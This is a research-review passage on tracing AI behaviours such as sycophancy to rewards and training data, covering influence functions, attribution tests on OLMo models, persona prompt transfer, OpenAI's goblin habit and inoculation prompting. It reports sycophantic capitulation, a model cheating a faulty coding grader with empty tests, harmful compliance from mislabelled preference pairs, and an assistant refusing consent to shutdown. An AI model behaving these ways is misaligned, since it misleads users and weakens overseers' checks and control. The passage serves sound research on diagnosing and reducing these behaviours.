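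Shapira and colleagues next ask how a reward model comes to favour agreement. They consider pairs with one agreeing answer and one correction, and average the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing one. If people's choices fit the reward model's logistic form exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward whenever the average log-odds are positive. Winning most comparisons doesn't guarantee this. If agreement wins 60% of the time on nine pairs and 1% of the time on a tenth, it wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds are −0.09, so corrections get the higher average reward. When the fit isn't exact, the bias towards agreement has to be large enough to outweigh the error.

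They also conjecture that rewards favour sycophantic answers more when the people who write the prompts also rate the answers, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer an answer that agrees with it. ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings, for example, come from users rating answers to their own prompts. To test this, researchers could train one model on the users' ratings and another on independent raters' judgements of the same answers.

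The theorem assumes a reward model with unlimited data and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. The experiments check parts of it under more ordinary conditions. The team took many factual questions, each with a user's mistaken belief added, collected 64 agreeing answers and 64 corrections per question, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, agreeing answers had the higher average score. When the researchers applied best-of-$n$ sampling, sycophancy rose with $n$ on those prompts and fell on the others.

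This supports the predicted direction, but it is a fairly easy test, since picking the highest-scoring answers favours the kind of answer that scores higher. The candidate answers also came from instructions to agree or to correct, whereas the theorem concerns answers the reference model gives without such instructions. Shapira and colleagues also report that a checkpoint trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than its SFT checkpoint. They had no placebo run, so the difference could be due to the reward's content or to the rest of training.

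A fitted theory lets researchers predict the result before training. They can measure the reward gap and the starting rate, calculate the expected change at several values of $\beta$, and check whether real runs match. Agreement at several values would be better evidence for the proposed mechanism than one significant difference. OpenAI checked which outputs the reward for its "Nerdy" personality scored higher only after training, when it audited the reward.

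But the theory can't replace the placebo run, which measures the effects of training that the theorem leaves out. A coin-toss reward has the same expected value for every answer, so the optimal policy is the reference model and the theorem predicts no change. Yet Qwen's accuracy rose by 21.4 points under such a reward.

### Correcting the reward

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest correction that stops training from increasing agreement. On prompts that contain a false claim, it subtracts a penalty from every agreeing answer:

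$$r_{\text{corr}}(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda(x)\,g(x,y), \qquad \lambda(x)=\max\!\left\{0,\ \beta\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}.$$

Of all policies no more sycophantic than the reference model, this reward produces the one with the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum. If agreeing always scores 1 point higher, the penalty is 1 at every $\beta$. In the example with the charming answers, the penalty is zero at $\beta=5$ and about 2 at $\beta=1$, so a developer who optimises harder by lowering $\beta$ has to recalculate it.

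The correction needs a program that detects agreement, and a model in training may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The team has not tested the full method but cites earlier work in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy under best-of-$n$ by subtracting an agreement signal from the reward.

A large enough penalty lowers agreement whatever caused it, just as an instruction in a prompt can, so the drop alone doesn't show that the original reward was the cause. Subtracting exactly the advantage that agreement had in the real reward, as measured, is more informative. If the drift then shrinks to the level of a placebo run, that advantage probably caused the drift beyond that level.

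### Altered rewards and sycophancy

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 have changed the reward, but none appears to have trained a language model on rewards set by coin toss and then measured its sycophancy.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) comes closest to testing a corrected reward. The researchers trained reward models to ignore spurious features, using partly artificial data on sycophancy, and then trained chat models against them. The results are averages over three reinforcement-learning runs. Because the researchers constructed the data, the experiment tests whether a correction works on a bias they know about, not how much sycophancy the rewards used to train released models have caused. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests another corrected reward model on answers that are flattering but wrong, and finds it more accurate than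 a standard one in most settings. Only further training with that reward model could show whether a chat model would become less sycophantic.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) does the reverse, rewarding Qwen3-8B for agreeing with planted wrong answers. Before training, the model corrected the user in two of three sampled prompts. The paper concludes that the model strongly favours disagreement, but three prompts are too few to show that. It also takes the near-zero loss at the start of training as a sign of this preference, but GRPO's advantages average zero within each group, so the loss starts near zero regardless. A rare behaviour does slow this kind of experiment, though. If a model agrees 5% of the time, only 19% of groups of four answers contain an agreeing one, and the other groups provide no training signal about agreement.

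*From Preference Data to Personalization* has the most extensive comparison. The researchers used GRPO with written scoring rules, each emphasising or suppressing one value. They first chose 20 values closely linked to sycophancy, and emphasising the value produced more inappropriate agreement than a neutral condition for 19 of them. However, all 20 were compared with the same neutral condition, so an unusually low result for that condition could have made many of the values appear to increase inappropriate agreement.

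They then repeated the experiment with 20 values drawn at random. Emphasising "self-expression" gave more inappropriate agreement than suppressing it, and emphasising "intellectual objectivity" gave less. Because the training method was the same throughout, these differences in direction suggest that the content of the reward matters. But although the values were random, each set of rules still favoured something definite, so the experiment can't show how much agreement GRPO would add or remove if the reward carried no information.

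OLMo 3's final training stage would be a good place to run the missing placebo, because agreement with users on the Perez benchmark rose by 11.7 points there and the Allen Institute has released the prompts and rewards. Researchers could repeat the stage with the original rewards in some runs and rewards set by coin toss in others. Liu and colleagues found that opinions after SFT, DPO and GRPO varied between seeds with a standard deviation of up to 3.7 points. If sycophancy varies as much, two runs of each kind would be enough to detect an effect of the full 11.7 points, and seven of each would be enough to detect one half that size. If placebo runs vary as widely as they did on arithmetic, the experiment would need many more.

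## Training-data attribution

A placebo run can show that the content of a reward mattered, but not which training examples a model learned a behaviour from. Researchers use training-data attribution to look for those examples. They define an example's responsibility by a counterfactual: how the model's behaviour would change if the developer had trained it without that example. For a set of examples $S$ in the training data $D$, the effect is

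$$A(S)=\mathbb{E}_s\big[Y(T(w_0,D,L,h,s),p)\big]-\mathbb{E}_s\big[Y(T(w_0,D\setminus S,L,h,s),p)\big],$$

where $D\setminus S$ is the data without $S$ and the averages run over random seeds. Measuring this directly means retraining. The preference data for OLMo 2 contain 378,341 pairs, so measuring every pair's effect would take that many training runs, and several times more to average over seeds. Most attribution methods therefore estimate the effects from one trained model or a handful.

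### The influence function

Statisticians devised the best-known estimate, the influence function, in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The derivation, which Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) set out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, starts from the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise the average loss $J(\theta)$ over $N$ training examples. Give one example $z$ an extra weight $\epsilon$, so that the best weights become

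$$\theta^*(\epsilon)=\arg\min_\theta\; J(\theta)+\epsilon\,\ell(z,\theta),$$

where $\ell(z,\theta)$ is the loss on that example. Setting $\epsilon=-1/N$ cancels the example's share of the average, which amounts to removing it. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so $\nabla J(\theta^*(\epsilon))+\epsilon\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*(\epsilon))=0$ for every $\epsilon$. Differentiating this equation at $\epsilon=0$ gives

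$$H\,\frac{d\theta^*}{d\epsilon}+\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*)=0,$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$. Solving for $d\theta^*/d\epsilon$ and applying the chain rule shows that removing $z$ changes a measured quantity $f$ by approximately

$$\Delta f\approx\frac{1}{N}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta^*).$$

The gradient $\nabla\ell$ is the direction in which the loss on $z$ rises fastest. Training on $z$ pushes the weights the opposite way, so removing $z$ lets them move in this direction. The inverse Hessian determines how far they move. The same push moves them only a little where the average loss curves steeply, because the other examples hold them in place, and a long way where it is nearly flat. The gradient $\nabla f$ then converts this movement into a change in behaviour. Because $f$ has to vary smoothly with the weights, a researcher studying capitulation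 would use something like the log-odds of the wrong answer after an objection, not a count of switched answers.

Estimating an average shows how accurate the formula can be. Suppose 100 numbers have a mean of 10, and the loss on each number $z$ is $\tfrac12(\theta-z)^2$, so that the best $\theta$ is the mean and $H=1$. For a number equal to 60, the formula predicts that removal lowers the mean by 0.5, and the actual fall is 0.505. If ten of the numbers equal 60, the predictions add up to a fall of 5, but removing all ten lowers the mean by 5.56. The error grows because each removal leaves fewer numbers, so the next one shifts the mean more, while the formula predicts the same 0.5 each time.

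Applying the formula to many examples also takes little compute, because a researcher computes $\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}$ once for a behaviour and then needs only one gradient and one dot product per training example.

### Where the assumptions fail

The derivation of influence functions assumes that the loss has a unique minimum and that training has reached it. Large networks usually satisfy neither condition. Many settings of the weights can fit the data equally well, in which case the Hessian $H$ has no inverse. Developers also stop training early, when the gradient isn't zero and the loss may still curve downward in some directions. Grosse and colleagues cite several earlier studies that found influence functions inaccurate for modern networks.

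They therefore use a formula that estimates how the finished model would change if $z$ counted slightly more in the training loss, with penalties for changing the weights and the model's outputs on the training data. It applies whether or not training converged, and has the same form as before, except that a matrix that always has an inverse replaces $H$. Because the formula describes adjusting a finished model rather than training a different one from the start, Grosse and colleagues expect it to miss large reorganisations during training. They checked their estimates against the adjusted model, but left open how well that model matches a retrained one.

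Even the replacement matrix is far too large to store. For a model with seven billion weights, it would have about $5\times10^{19}$ entries. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller matrices. This let them study models with up to 52 billion weights.

In one case, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down. For the model with 52 billion weights, the most influential text was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with a crew that is about to leave. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential texts merely shared short strings of words with the assistant's reply. The assistant had been fine-tuned, but the calculation covered only pretraining, so it couldn't measure how much fine-tuning contributed to the refusal. *Scalable Multi-Stage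 Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends EK-FAC to models that are pretrained and then fine-tuned.

### Checking estimates against retraining

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes several other ways to estimate the counterfactual. Some methods, such as TracIn, follow training instead of assuming that it converged. A gradient step of size $\eta$ on an example changes $f$ by about $-\eta\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla\ell$, and TracIn adds up these products over saved checkpoints, without using a Hessian. TRAK compresses the gradients by random projection and averages over several models. Datamodels estimate the counterfactual most directly, by training thousands of models on random subsets of the data and fitting a linear formula to the results.

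The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and predict the result of training on each one by adding up the scores of the examples in it. They then retrain on every subset and calculate the rank correlation between predictions and results. *LoRIF* (2026) trained five small GPT-2 models on each of 100 subsets, 500 in all.

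Differences between seeds make a method look worse than it is. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that with $R$ retrainings per subset, the expected correlation is

$$\rho_R=\frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation without seed noise and $\lambda$ is the variance due to seeds divided by the variance due to the choice of subset. (The formula is for ordinary correlation, which they convert to rank correlation afterwards.) They estimated $\lambda$ at 3.43 for a small image classifier and 0.39 for GPT-2. For the classifier, a single retraining per subset would therefore cut the correlation to 48% of its true value, and even five would leave it at 77%. For GPT-2, five retrainings preserve 96%. Vary and colleagues correct for the noise by estimating its variance, which lets them reproduce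 the standard five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

These checks all use models far smaller than a modern chat model. For larger models, researchers often use the tail-patch score, which doesn't require retraining from scratch. They train the finished model a little further on the highest-scoring examples and measure how much more likely the text being traced becomes. *LoRIF* reports that this score agreed closely with the linear datamodeling score for all but one of the attribution methods compared. But the tail-patch score measures the effect of adding examples to a finished model, which may differ from the effect of leaving them out from the start. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) tested removal by deleting the top 20, 50 or 100 examples and retraining from scratch, but for only four passages.

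A good result on random subsets doesn't guarantee that deleting the top-ranked examples will remove a behaviour. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) notes that individual scores miss some of the joint effects of examples. If either of two examples is enough to teach a behaviour, each has an individual effect of zero, although deleting both would remove the behaviour.

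### Preference pairs and sampled answers

For a preference pair, the gradient of the DPO loss is

$$-\beta\,\sigma\big(-\beta(h_c-h_r)\big)\Big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_c|x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x)\Big],$$

where $h_c$ and $h_r$ are the values of $h_\theta$ for the chosen and rejected answers. The bracket depends on how the two answers differ, which is why a pair of equally flattering answers may do little to encourage flattery. The factor in front of the bracket starts at $\beta/2$ and shrinks as the model learns to prefer the chosen answer. A pair that arrives after many similar ones therefore has less effect than it would have had at the start.

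Swapping the labels reverses the sign of the bracket, so if effects added up, swapping a pair's labels would change the behaviour about twice as much as deleting the pair.

In reinforcement learning, the model trains on answers it generates during training. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) therefore analyses each round of training separately. In each round, the model generates a batch of outputs and updates on it, and an adapted version of TracIn scores each record by its effect on that update. *RL-IF* (2026) argues that this captures only part of an example's influence, because the example can also affect later updates and change what the model samples in later rounds.

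Suppose a few well-rewarded answers early in training raise a model's rate of flattery from 5% to 6%. The next batch will contain slightly more flattery to reinforce, and after many rounds the rate might reach 40%. If a researcher deletes the early answers but replays the later ones as recorded, the measured effect may be much smaller than if the model samples new answers after the deletion. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) makes the general point that two counterfactuals can agree for a fixed dataset but differ once the model shapes its own future data. Researchers who report the influence of a sampled answer therefore have to state what happens to the later ones.

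GRPO further complicates attribution because it scores each answer relative to its group. If only one of four answers earns a reward and a researcher deletes it, the remaining three have equal rewards and the group no longer affects the weights. For OLMo 3's last training stage, outsiders can't attribute even a single round of updates in the original run, since the developers released the prompts but not the answers the model sampled.

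### Tracing harmful compliance in OLMo 2

Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, compared activations instead of gradients. They first clustered user prompts and preference pairs from OLMo 2 by similarity, without choosing a behaviour in advance. One cluster led them to a flaw that DPO had introduced. The model usually refused harmful requests, but it sometimes complied when the request ended with a harmless instruction such as a word limit, whereas the SFT checkpoint almost never complied with such requests.

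To trace the flaw, they took prompts to which the SFT checkpoint gave a safe response $r_0$ and the DPO checkpoint a harmful response $r_1$. Let $\bar a(p,r)$ be the SFT checkpoint's average activation at one layer as it reads the response $r$ to the prompt $p$. The behaviour-change vector and the vector for a preference pair $d$ are

$$v_{\text{behaviour}}=\bar a(p,r_1)-\bar a(p,r_0),\qquad v_d=\bar a(p_d,y_c)-\bar a(p_d,y_r),$$

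and the pair's score is the cosine of the angle between them,

$$\text{score}(d)=\frac{v_{\text{behaviour}}\cdot v_d}{\|v_{\text{behaviour}}\|\,\|v_d\|}.$$

A cosine score near 1 means that moving from the rejected answer to the chosen one changes the activations in much the same direction as moving from the safe response to the harmful one. The researchers averaged the behaviour-change vector over 150 prompts. Adding this average to the SFT checkpoint's activations raised compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 29% when the requests included an extra instruction, but had little effect when they didn't. The vector evidently captures something about the behaviour, but no theorem relates the cosine to the effect of removing a pair.

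Xiao and Aranguri therefore removed the top-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO stage from the SFT checkpoint. In other runs, they kept those pairs but swapped their labels. For comparison, they selected pairs at random, with a gradient-based method called LESS, or with a language model that judged how toxic each answer was. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses, which was 7.63% with the original data.

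| Pairs selected by | 3,000 removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | 30,000 swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 6.78 | 8.18 | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| LESS | 3.75 | 3.10 | 5.78 | 2.51 |
| Activation vectors | 5.13 | 3.30 | 2.86 | 1.66 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.48 | 3.90 | 3.61 | 3.73 |

Removing the 30,000 pairs with the highest cosines cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping their labels cut it by 78%. Xiao and Aranguri's margins of error account for the choice of test prompts, but not for differences between training runs. But the three runs with randomly removed pairs all stayed between 6.67% and 8.18%, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain a fall to 2.86%, though it could explain a difference of half a percentage point between methods.

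The swapping result needs more caution because swapping 30,000 random pairs lowered the rate by 2.7 points, almost half as much as swapping the top-ranked ones. Some of the 78% may come from reversing that many labels, whichever pairs they belong to. Swapping the 3,000 or 12,000 pairs that the activation vectors ranked highest also lowered the rate less than deleting them did, so swapping didn't have twice the effect of deletion.

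Reading the top-ranked pairs revealed the cause. In many of them, the automatic judge had labelled the answers the wrong way round, so the chosen answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected answer refused it. Removing the 3,000 pairs that the toxicity judge ranked highest, less than 1% of the data, cut the behaviour by 54%.

### Looking for sycophancy in OLMo 3's data

Blank and colleagues applied the same approach to the preference data that had raised OLMo 3's capitulation rate. They built a behaviour-change vector from conversations in which a user objects to a correct answer, then ranked the preference pairs by cosine similarity to it. Using this ranking to remove up to 60,000 of about 260,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

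A poor vector could have caused this failure. Xiao and Aranguri ran both responses through the SFT checkpoint, but Blank and colleagues ran the DPO model's responses through the DPO model, so their vector also includes differences in how the two checkpoints represent the same text. Xiao and Aranguri had tried using the later checkpoint this way and found it worked less well.

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a vector from the SFT checkpoint alone, using pairs of replies that explicitly gave in to an objection or stood firm. Steering with this vector could move the share of changed answers anywhere from 0% to 90%. But removing the 30,000 pairs that ranked highest on the vector reduced sycophancy only slightly, though the reduction was statistically significant.

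Fel and colleagues then examined the text that activated the vector most strongly. It looked much like the text that activated a random vector, and most of the patterns they could identify involved formatting or sentence boundaries. A language-model judge marked under 1% of the answers as sycophantic, and more of those had been rejected than chosen. A vector can therefore control a behaviour very well without helping researchers find the examples that taught the model that behaviour.

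Blank and colleagues also tried logit-linear selection, a method that Aden-Ali and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2026. It starts with a system prompt $s$ that describes the behaviour and measures how much the prompt raises the probability of each answer:

$$\Delta(x,y)=\log\pi(y|x,s)-\log\pi(y|x).$$

A pair's weight is $\Delta(x,y_c)-\Delta(x,y_r)$ divided by the combined length of the two answers. In a pair with a high weight, the preferred answer is one that the model would be more likely to write under $s$, so training on such pairs should make the model act as if it had received that prompt. This weighting can detect preferences too faint for a reader to notice, which a search for overtly sycophantic answers would miss.

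The team tested 12 system prompts and chose one that told the model to yield to social pressure. That prompt raised the rate of switched answers from 22.6% to 38.6%, whereas one that called the model extremely sycophantic raised it by only 0.8 points. They then trained models on the 25,000 delta-learning pairs with the highest weights and on 25,000 random ones. With OLMo 3's training settings, the two sets produced equally sycophantic models. With the settings that Aden-Ali and colleagues used, the selected pairs raised sycophancy less than 3 points more than the random pairs did. Removing the selected pairs from the delta-learning data didn't reduce sycophancy either.

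The same method did work on Tulu 2.5, an older preference dataset that Allen Institute researchers built without delta learning. This shows that the method can find a sycophancy signal in some datasets, which makes its failure on OLMo 3's data much more informative. Blank and colleagues conclude that the signal in OLMo 3's data is diffuse, with a great many pairs each contributing a little.

### Why filtering fails on a diffuse signal

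Suppose DPO on 300,000 pairs raises the log-odds of capitulation by 1.2, which takes the rate from 12.5% to 32%. If 3,000 mislabelled pairs account for the whole increase and an attribution method ranks them all in the top 30,000, removing those 30,000 returns the rate to 12.5%. If every pair contributes equally, each one adds 0.000004 to the log-odds, and removing any 30,000 lowers the rate only to about 30%. The data cause the entire increase in both cases, but in the second, even a perfect attribution method couldn't help, because it would give every pair the same score.

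Filtering therefore works only when a small part of the data is responsible for most of the behaviour. This was true of OLMo 2's harmful compliance but apparently isn't true of OLMo 3's capitulation. Blank and colleagues point out that a developer could discard over 70% of the preference data and get the same level of sycophancy, since a random 75,000 delta-learning pairs were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint. The pretraining influences that Grosse and colleagues estimated were also spread over many texts, although a few texts mattered far more than most.

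A signal spread across many training examples may still be traceable to a group of them. Blank and colleagues found a large effect when they retrained on the delta-learning pairs as a group. The effect disappeared when they reversed which teacher wrote the chosen answers. Xiao and Aranguri looked for source models whose answers appeared unusually often among the top-ranked pairs. Removing every pair from four such models cut harmful compliance by up to 85%, more than any of their deletions of individual pairs. Developers who record which model wrote each answer can run this kind of test even when no single answer looks suspicious.

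### What a ranking can't show about the objective

The formula for $A(S)$ holds the training objective $L$ fixed and changes only the data, so attribution scores compare possible datasets under one objective. A pair of answers might have a large effect under DPO and almost none under SFT, but a ranking calculated from the DPO run wouldn't show this difference. Testing the objective's effect requires changing the loss or the reward.

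A failed search for the training examples responsible for a behaviour does not show that the training objective caused it. Blank and colleagues suggest that sycophancy is a feature of preference learning itself, because it grew with the amount of data in much the same way as the model's success at the DPO task. But their own results with reversed labels and with Tülu 3's original pairs show that DPO doesn't produce sycophancy without suitable data.

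Fel and colleagues also changed the training objective while keeping the data the same. They added a penalty to the DPO loss that discouraged the model from using their sycophancy direction to tell chosen answers from rejected ones. Sycophancy stayed near the SFT level, and the model kept the improvement on other benchmarks that DPO normally brings. Filtering the data had lost some of that improvement, much as a lower learning rate would. The result shows that a developer can block the behaviour without finding the examples responsible but, as with any large penalty, it doesn't show what caused the behaviour.

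A high score for an individual example is also only a hypothesis about its effect on the model, because some example will rank first even if none of them matters. If the vectors for 378,341 pairs pointed in random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions, their cosines with any fixed vector would typically be about 0.016 in size, and the highest would be about 0.07. The top pair would clearly stand out from the rest even though it had no special effect on the model.

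To test a ranking of training examples, researchers have to remove the top examples, retrain from the same checkpoint and compare the result with runs in which the same number of examples were removed at random, using several seeds for each. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all of OLMo 2's preference pairs by activations for about $10 of computing time, but each test of the ranking required another full DPO run. They therefore tested one behaviour thoroughly and did not run retraining tests on the others they had found, such as longer replies to short greetings.

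## Behaviour rewarded under one prompt and shown under another

Every training example contains a prompt, so a prompt can influence a model's behaviour both during training, as part of the text the model learns from, and at test time, as part of the text it responds to. Suppose a developer rewards a verbal habit only when the system prompt describes a playful persona, and the habit later appears in conversations without the persona. The habit looks training-induced because it doesn't depend on the persona being in the test prompt. But the training prompt may also have affected how far the habit spread, since the same reward under another prompt might have made it spread further or hardly at all.

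A network uses the same weights for all prompts, so an update that makes a word more likely after one prompt can make it more likely after others. The formula for the ideal result of reward training doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. According to the formula, a reward given only under the persona would leave behaviour under every other prompt unchanged.

### Crossing training prompts with test prompts

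An experimenter can study this transfer by training copies of one checkpoint under different prompts, then testing each copy under all of those prompts. The rates below are invented.

| | Tested with the persona | Tested without it |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4% | 1% |
| Trained with the persona | 60% | 20% |
| Trained without it | 45% | 50% |

Before training, the persona's effect is only 3 points (first row). After training with the persona, the habit appears in 60% of answers when the prompt matches and in 20% when the persona is absent. The 20% rate is 19 points above the starting rate, and this difference is the transfer. Training on the same answers without the persona would have produced a rate of 50% in ordinary conversations (last row), so including the persona in training lowered that rate by 30 points.

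With only the second model, an experimenter could remove the persona, see the rate fall from 60% to 20%, and attribute 40 points to the prompt. Another could compare checkpoints without the persona and attribute 19 points to training. Both would be right, but neither comparison would show that a different training prompt would have changed the result. The grid also needs a copy trained with the persona on answers that lack the habit, to check whether any training under that prompt has a similar effect. In SFT, every copy can be trained on identical answers, but in reinforcement learning the prompt influences which answers the model samples, so the measured effect of the training prompt includes the effect of training on different answers.

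Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, ran a much larger grid. They used SFT to teach Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B four behaviours: mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with users about mathematics, and cheating on coding tests. With 15 system prompts for each behaviour, this gave 120 models. They summarise each model by its narrowness,

$$\Delta(A) = Y(w_A, A) - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{B \in S} Y(w_A, B),$$

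where $w_A$ is the model trained under prompt $A$, and $S$ contains the other test prompts, except any that ask for the behaviour. A value near zero can mean that the behaviour spread everywhere or that the model never learned it, so the two rates need reporting as well.

Behaviour trained under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" also appeared often under other prompts. After this training, Qwen3-4B mentioned goblins in 56.0% of answers under that prompt and 39.4% under the others, and it cheated at nearly the same rate in both cases (69.0% and 69.5%). Training under more distinctive personas tended to confine the behaviour to the training prompt. Zhao and colleagues measured how far each system prompt moved the model's activations from those under its default prompt. This distance, measured before any fine-tuning, predicted how narrowly the behaviour would be confined, with an average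 correlation of 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama.

They also changed the distance directly by first training Qwen3-4B, on unrelated web text, to answer under a "Playful Mentor" prompt as it would under the default one. They then taught it each behaviour under the Playful Mentor prompt. Narrowness fell from 18.5 points to −0.1 for cheating and from 26.0 to 5.6 for sycophancy, but only from 61.9 to 51.3 for goblins. Similarity to the default prompt therefore seems to help behaviour spread, though it doesn't determine how far a particular behaviour spreads.

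### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why ChatGPT increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in its metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that it was overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked its verbal habits. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52%, though OpenAI gives no absolute rates. These figures show that ChatGPT's output changed, but they can't attribute the change to the model's weights, because system prompts and users' questions may have changed too.

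The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI noticed that it was concentrated among users who had selected a personality called "Nerdy". The system prompt for this personality described an enthusiastic, playful mentor and told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". It didn't mention goblins in the passages OpenAI published. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. Mentions per response were therefore about 78 times as frequent with Nerdy as elsewhere:

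$$\frac{66.7/2.5}{33.3/97.5} \approx 78.$$

This large difference is a good reason to investigate the personality, but the comparison doesn't isolate the prompt's effect, because people who choose a nerdy persona may talk more about fantasy games. A prompt ablation, which sends the same messages with and without the Nerdy prompt, would remove that confound. Repeating this on an older checkpoint would show whether the prompt already had this effect or gained it in later training.

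OpenAI next used Codex, its coding agent, to help compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for outputs with these words. This is strong evidence for how the habit could have grown under the Nerdy prompt. Those outputs may also have been more playful in other ways. Rescoring them with only the creature replaced would show whether the word itself raised the score, although training could spread the word either way.

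The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, so OpenAI still had to explain why goblins appeared in responses without it. It tracked mentions with and without the prompt during training, and they rose by nearly the same relative proportion. Suppose goblins appear in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy responses and 1 of every 10,000 others, and both rates double. The rate rises by 78 per 10,000 under Nerdy and by only 1 per 10,000 elsewhere, but because so few responses use that personality, a third of the extra mentions reach users who never chose it.

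The rates of creature mentions with and without the Nerdy prompt are the most direct evidence of transfer in the account, because they come from the same weights under two test prompts throughout training. They fill two columns of the grid but cover only one training condition. Both rates would rise if the behaviour transferred from the Nerdy prompt, but they could also rise without transfer if another reward or dataset favoured creatures.

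Training on reused outputs is a second way the habit could have spread. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's SFT data, along with suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate. If earlier models wrote these answers, GPT-5.5 could have learned the habit from them without the Nerdy prompt. Finding the words in the data makes this explanation credible but doesn't measure how much of the habit came from those examples.

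OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and goblin mentions fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. If former Nerdy users then saw these mentions at the same rate as other users, the total would have fallen by about 66%. GPT-5.5 never launched with the personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy. The Nerdy prompt was therefore not necessary at test time to produce the behaviour. Comparing the two models can't separate the effect of the reward from that of the reused data, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had identified the cause, and the models presumably differed in many other ways.

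OpenAI concludes that the wider habit came from the Nerdy training, and this best explains its evidence as a whole. But it doesn't report a run of the same training without the Nerdy reward, tested with and without the Nerdy prompt. If goblins stayed rare without the prompt in that run but became more common without it in a repeat of the original, that would show that the reward caused the spread. Training each version with and without the reused answers, four runs in all, would separate the two routes. OpenAI later removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data, but because it made both changes together, their effects can't be separated.

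For GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI also added an instruction against the habit. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reports that the instruction appeared twice in the system prompt and barred talk of such creatures unless it was "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI published a command that removes the instruction, so outsiders can run this prompt ablation and measure how well the instruction works, though they can't carry out the missing training run.

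Rewards can also have this kind of effect in a smaller experiment. Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems with GRPO and a faulty grader, which the model could fool by writing its own empty test. Before training, the model never did this under any of four test prompts. Afterwards, it cheated in 49.8% of answers under the training prompt, 41.8% under the default prompt and 53.6% under a prompt that forbade cheating. Training with a repaired grader would have been a useful control, but such a specific trick is unlikely to become common without a reward for it.

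The spread of cheating also depended on what else was in the training objective. When the researchers added a penalty for departing from the original model's answers under the default prompt, cheating fell to at most 0.2% under all four prompts, including the training prompt, where the penalty didn't apply. Most of the gain in accuracy remained. The researchers suggest that the penalty made cheating rarer under every prompt, so the model seldom sampled it in training and the reward had little to reinforce.

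### Asking for the unwanted behaviour during training

Behaviour trained under one prompt can appear under others, yet two studies from October 2025 found that asking for bad behaviour during training can reduce it afterwards. In this method, called inoculation prompting, researchers keep the training answers but add an instruction that requests their unwanted trait, then test the model without that instruction.

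In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both traits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training prompt, the model answered new questions in English but still often used capitals. In another dataset, half the answers were in Spanish and half in French. After ordinary training on it, the model answered in Spanish about 60% of the time. When they added the Spanish instruction to only the Spanish half, the model reliably answered in French.

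This is probably because the instruction leaves less for training to change. In a simple model, SFT adjusts the log-odds $z$ of a trait that every training answer shows. The loss is $-\log\sigma(z)$, and its slope is $-(1-p)$, where $p=\sigma(z)$ is the model's current probability of showing the trait. If $p$ is 0.10 without the instruction and 0.95 with it, the first update raises $z$ 18 times as much without the instruction.

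*Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested a prediction of this explanation, that instructions which bring out a trait more strongly before training should protect against it better. The strength of the trait under an instruction before training correlated with the protection that instruction gave, at between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case used a base model that didn't follow the instructions, so its behaviour under them couldn't predict how well they would protect. The paper labelled each result with both its training prompt and its test prompt. Its four settings included training on solutions that cheated on coding tests. Two of four inoculation prompts left a model writing more correct solutions than before training, even though every solution it had learned from cheated.

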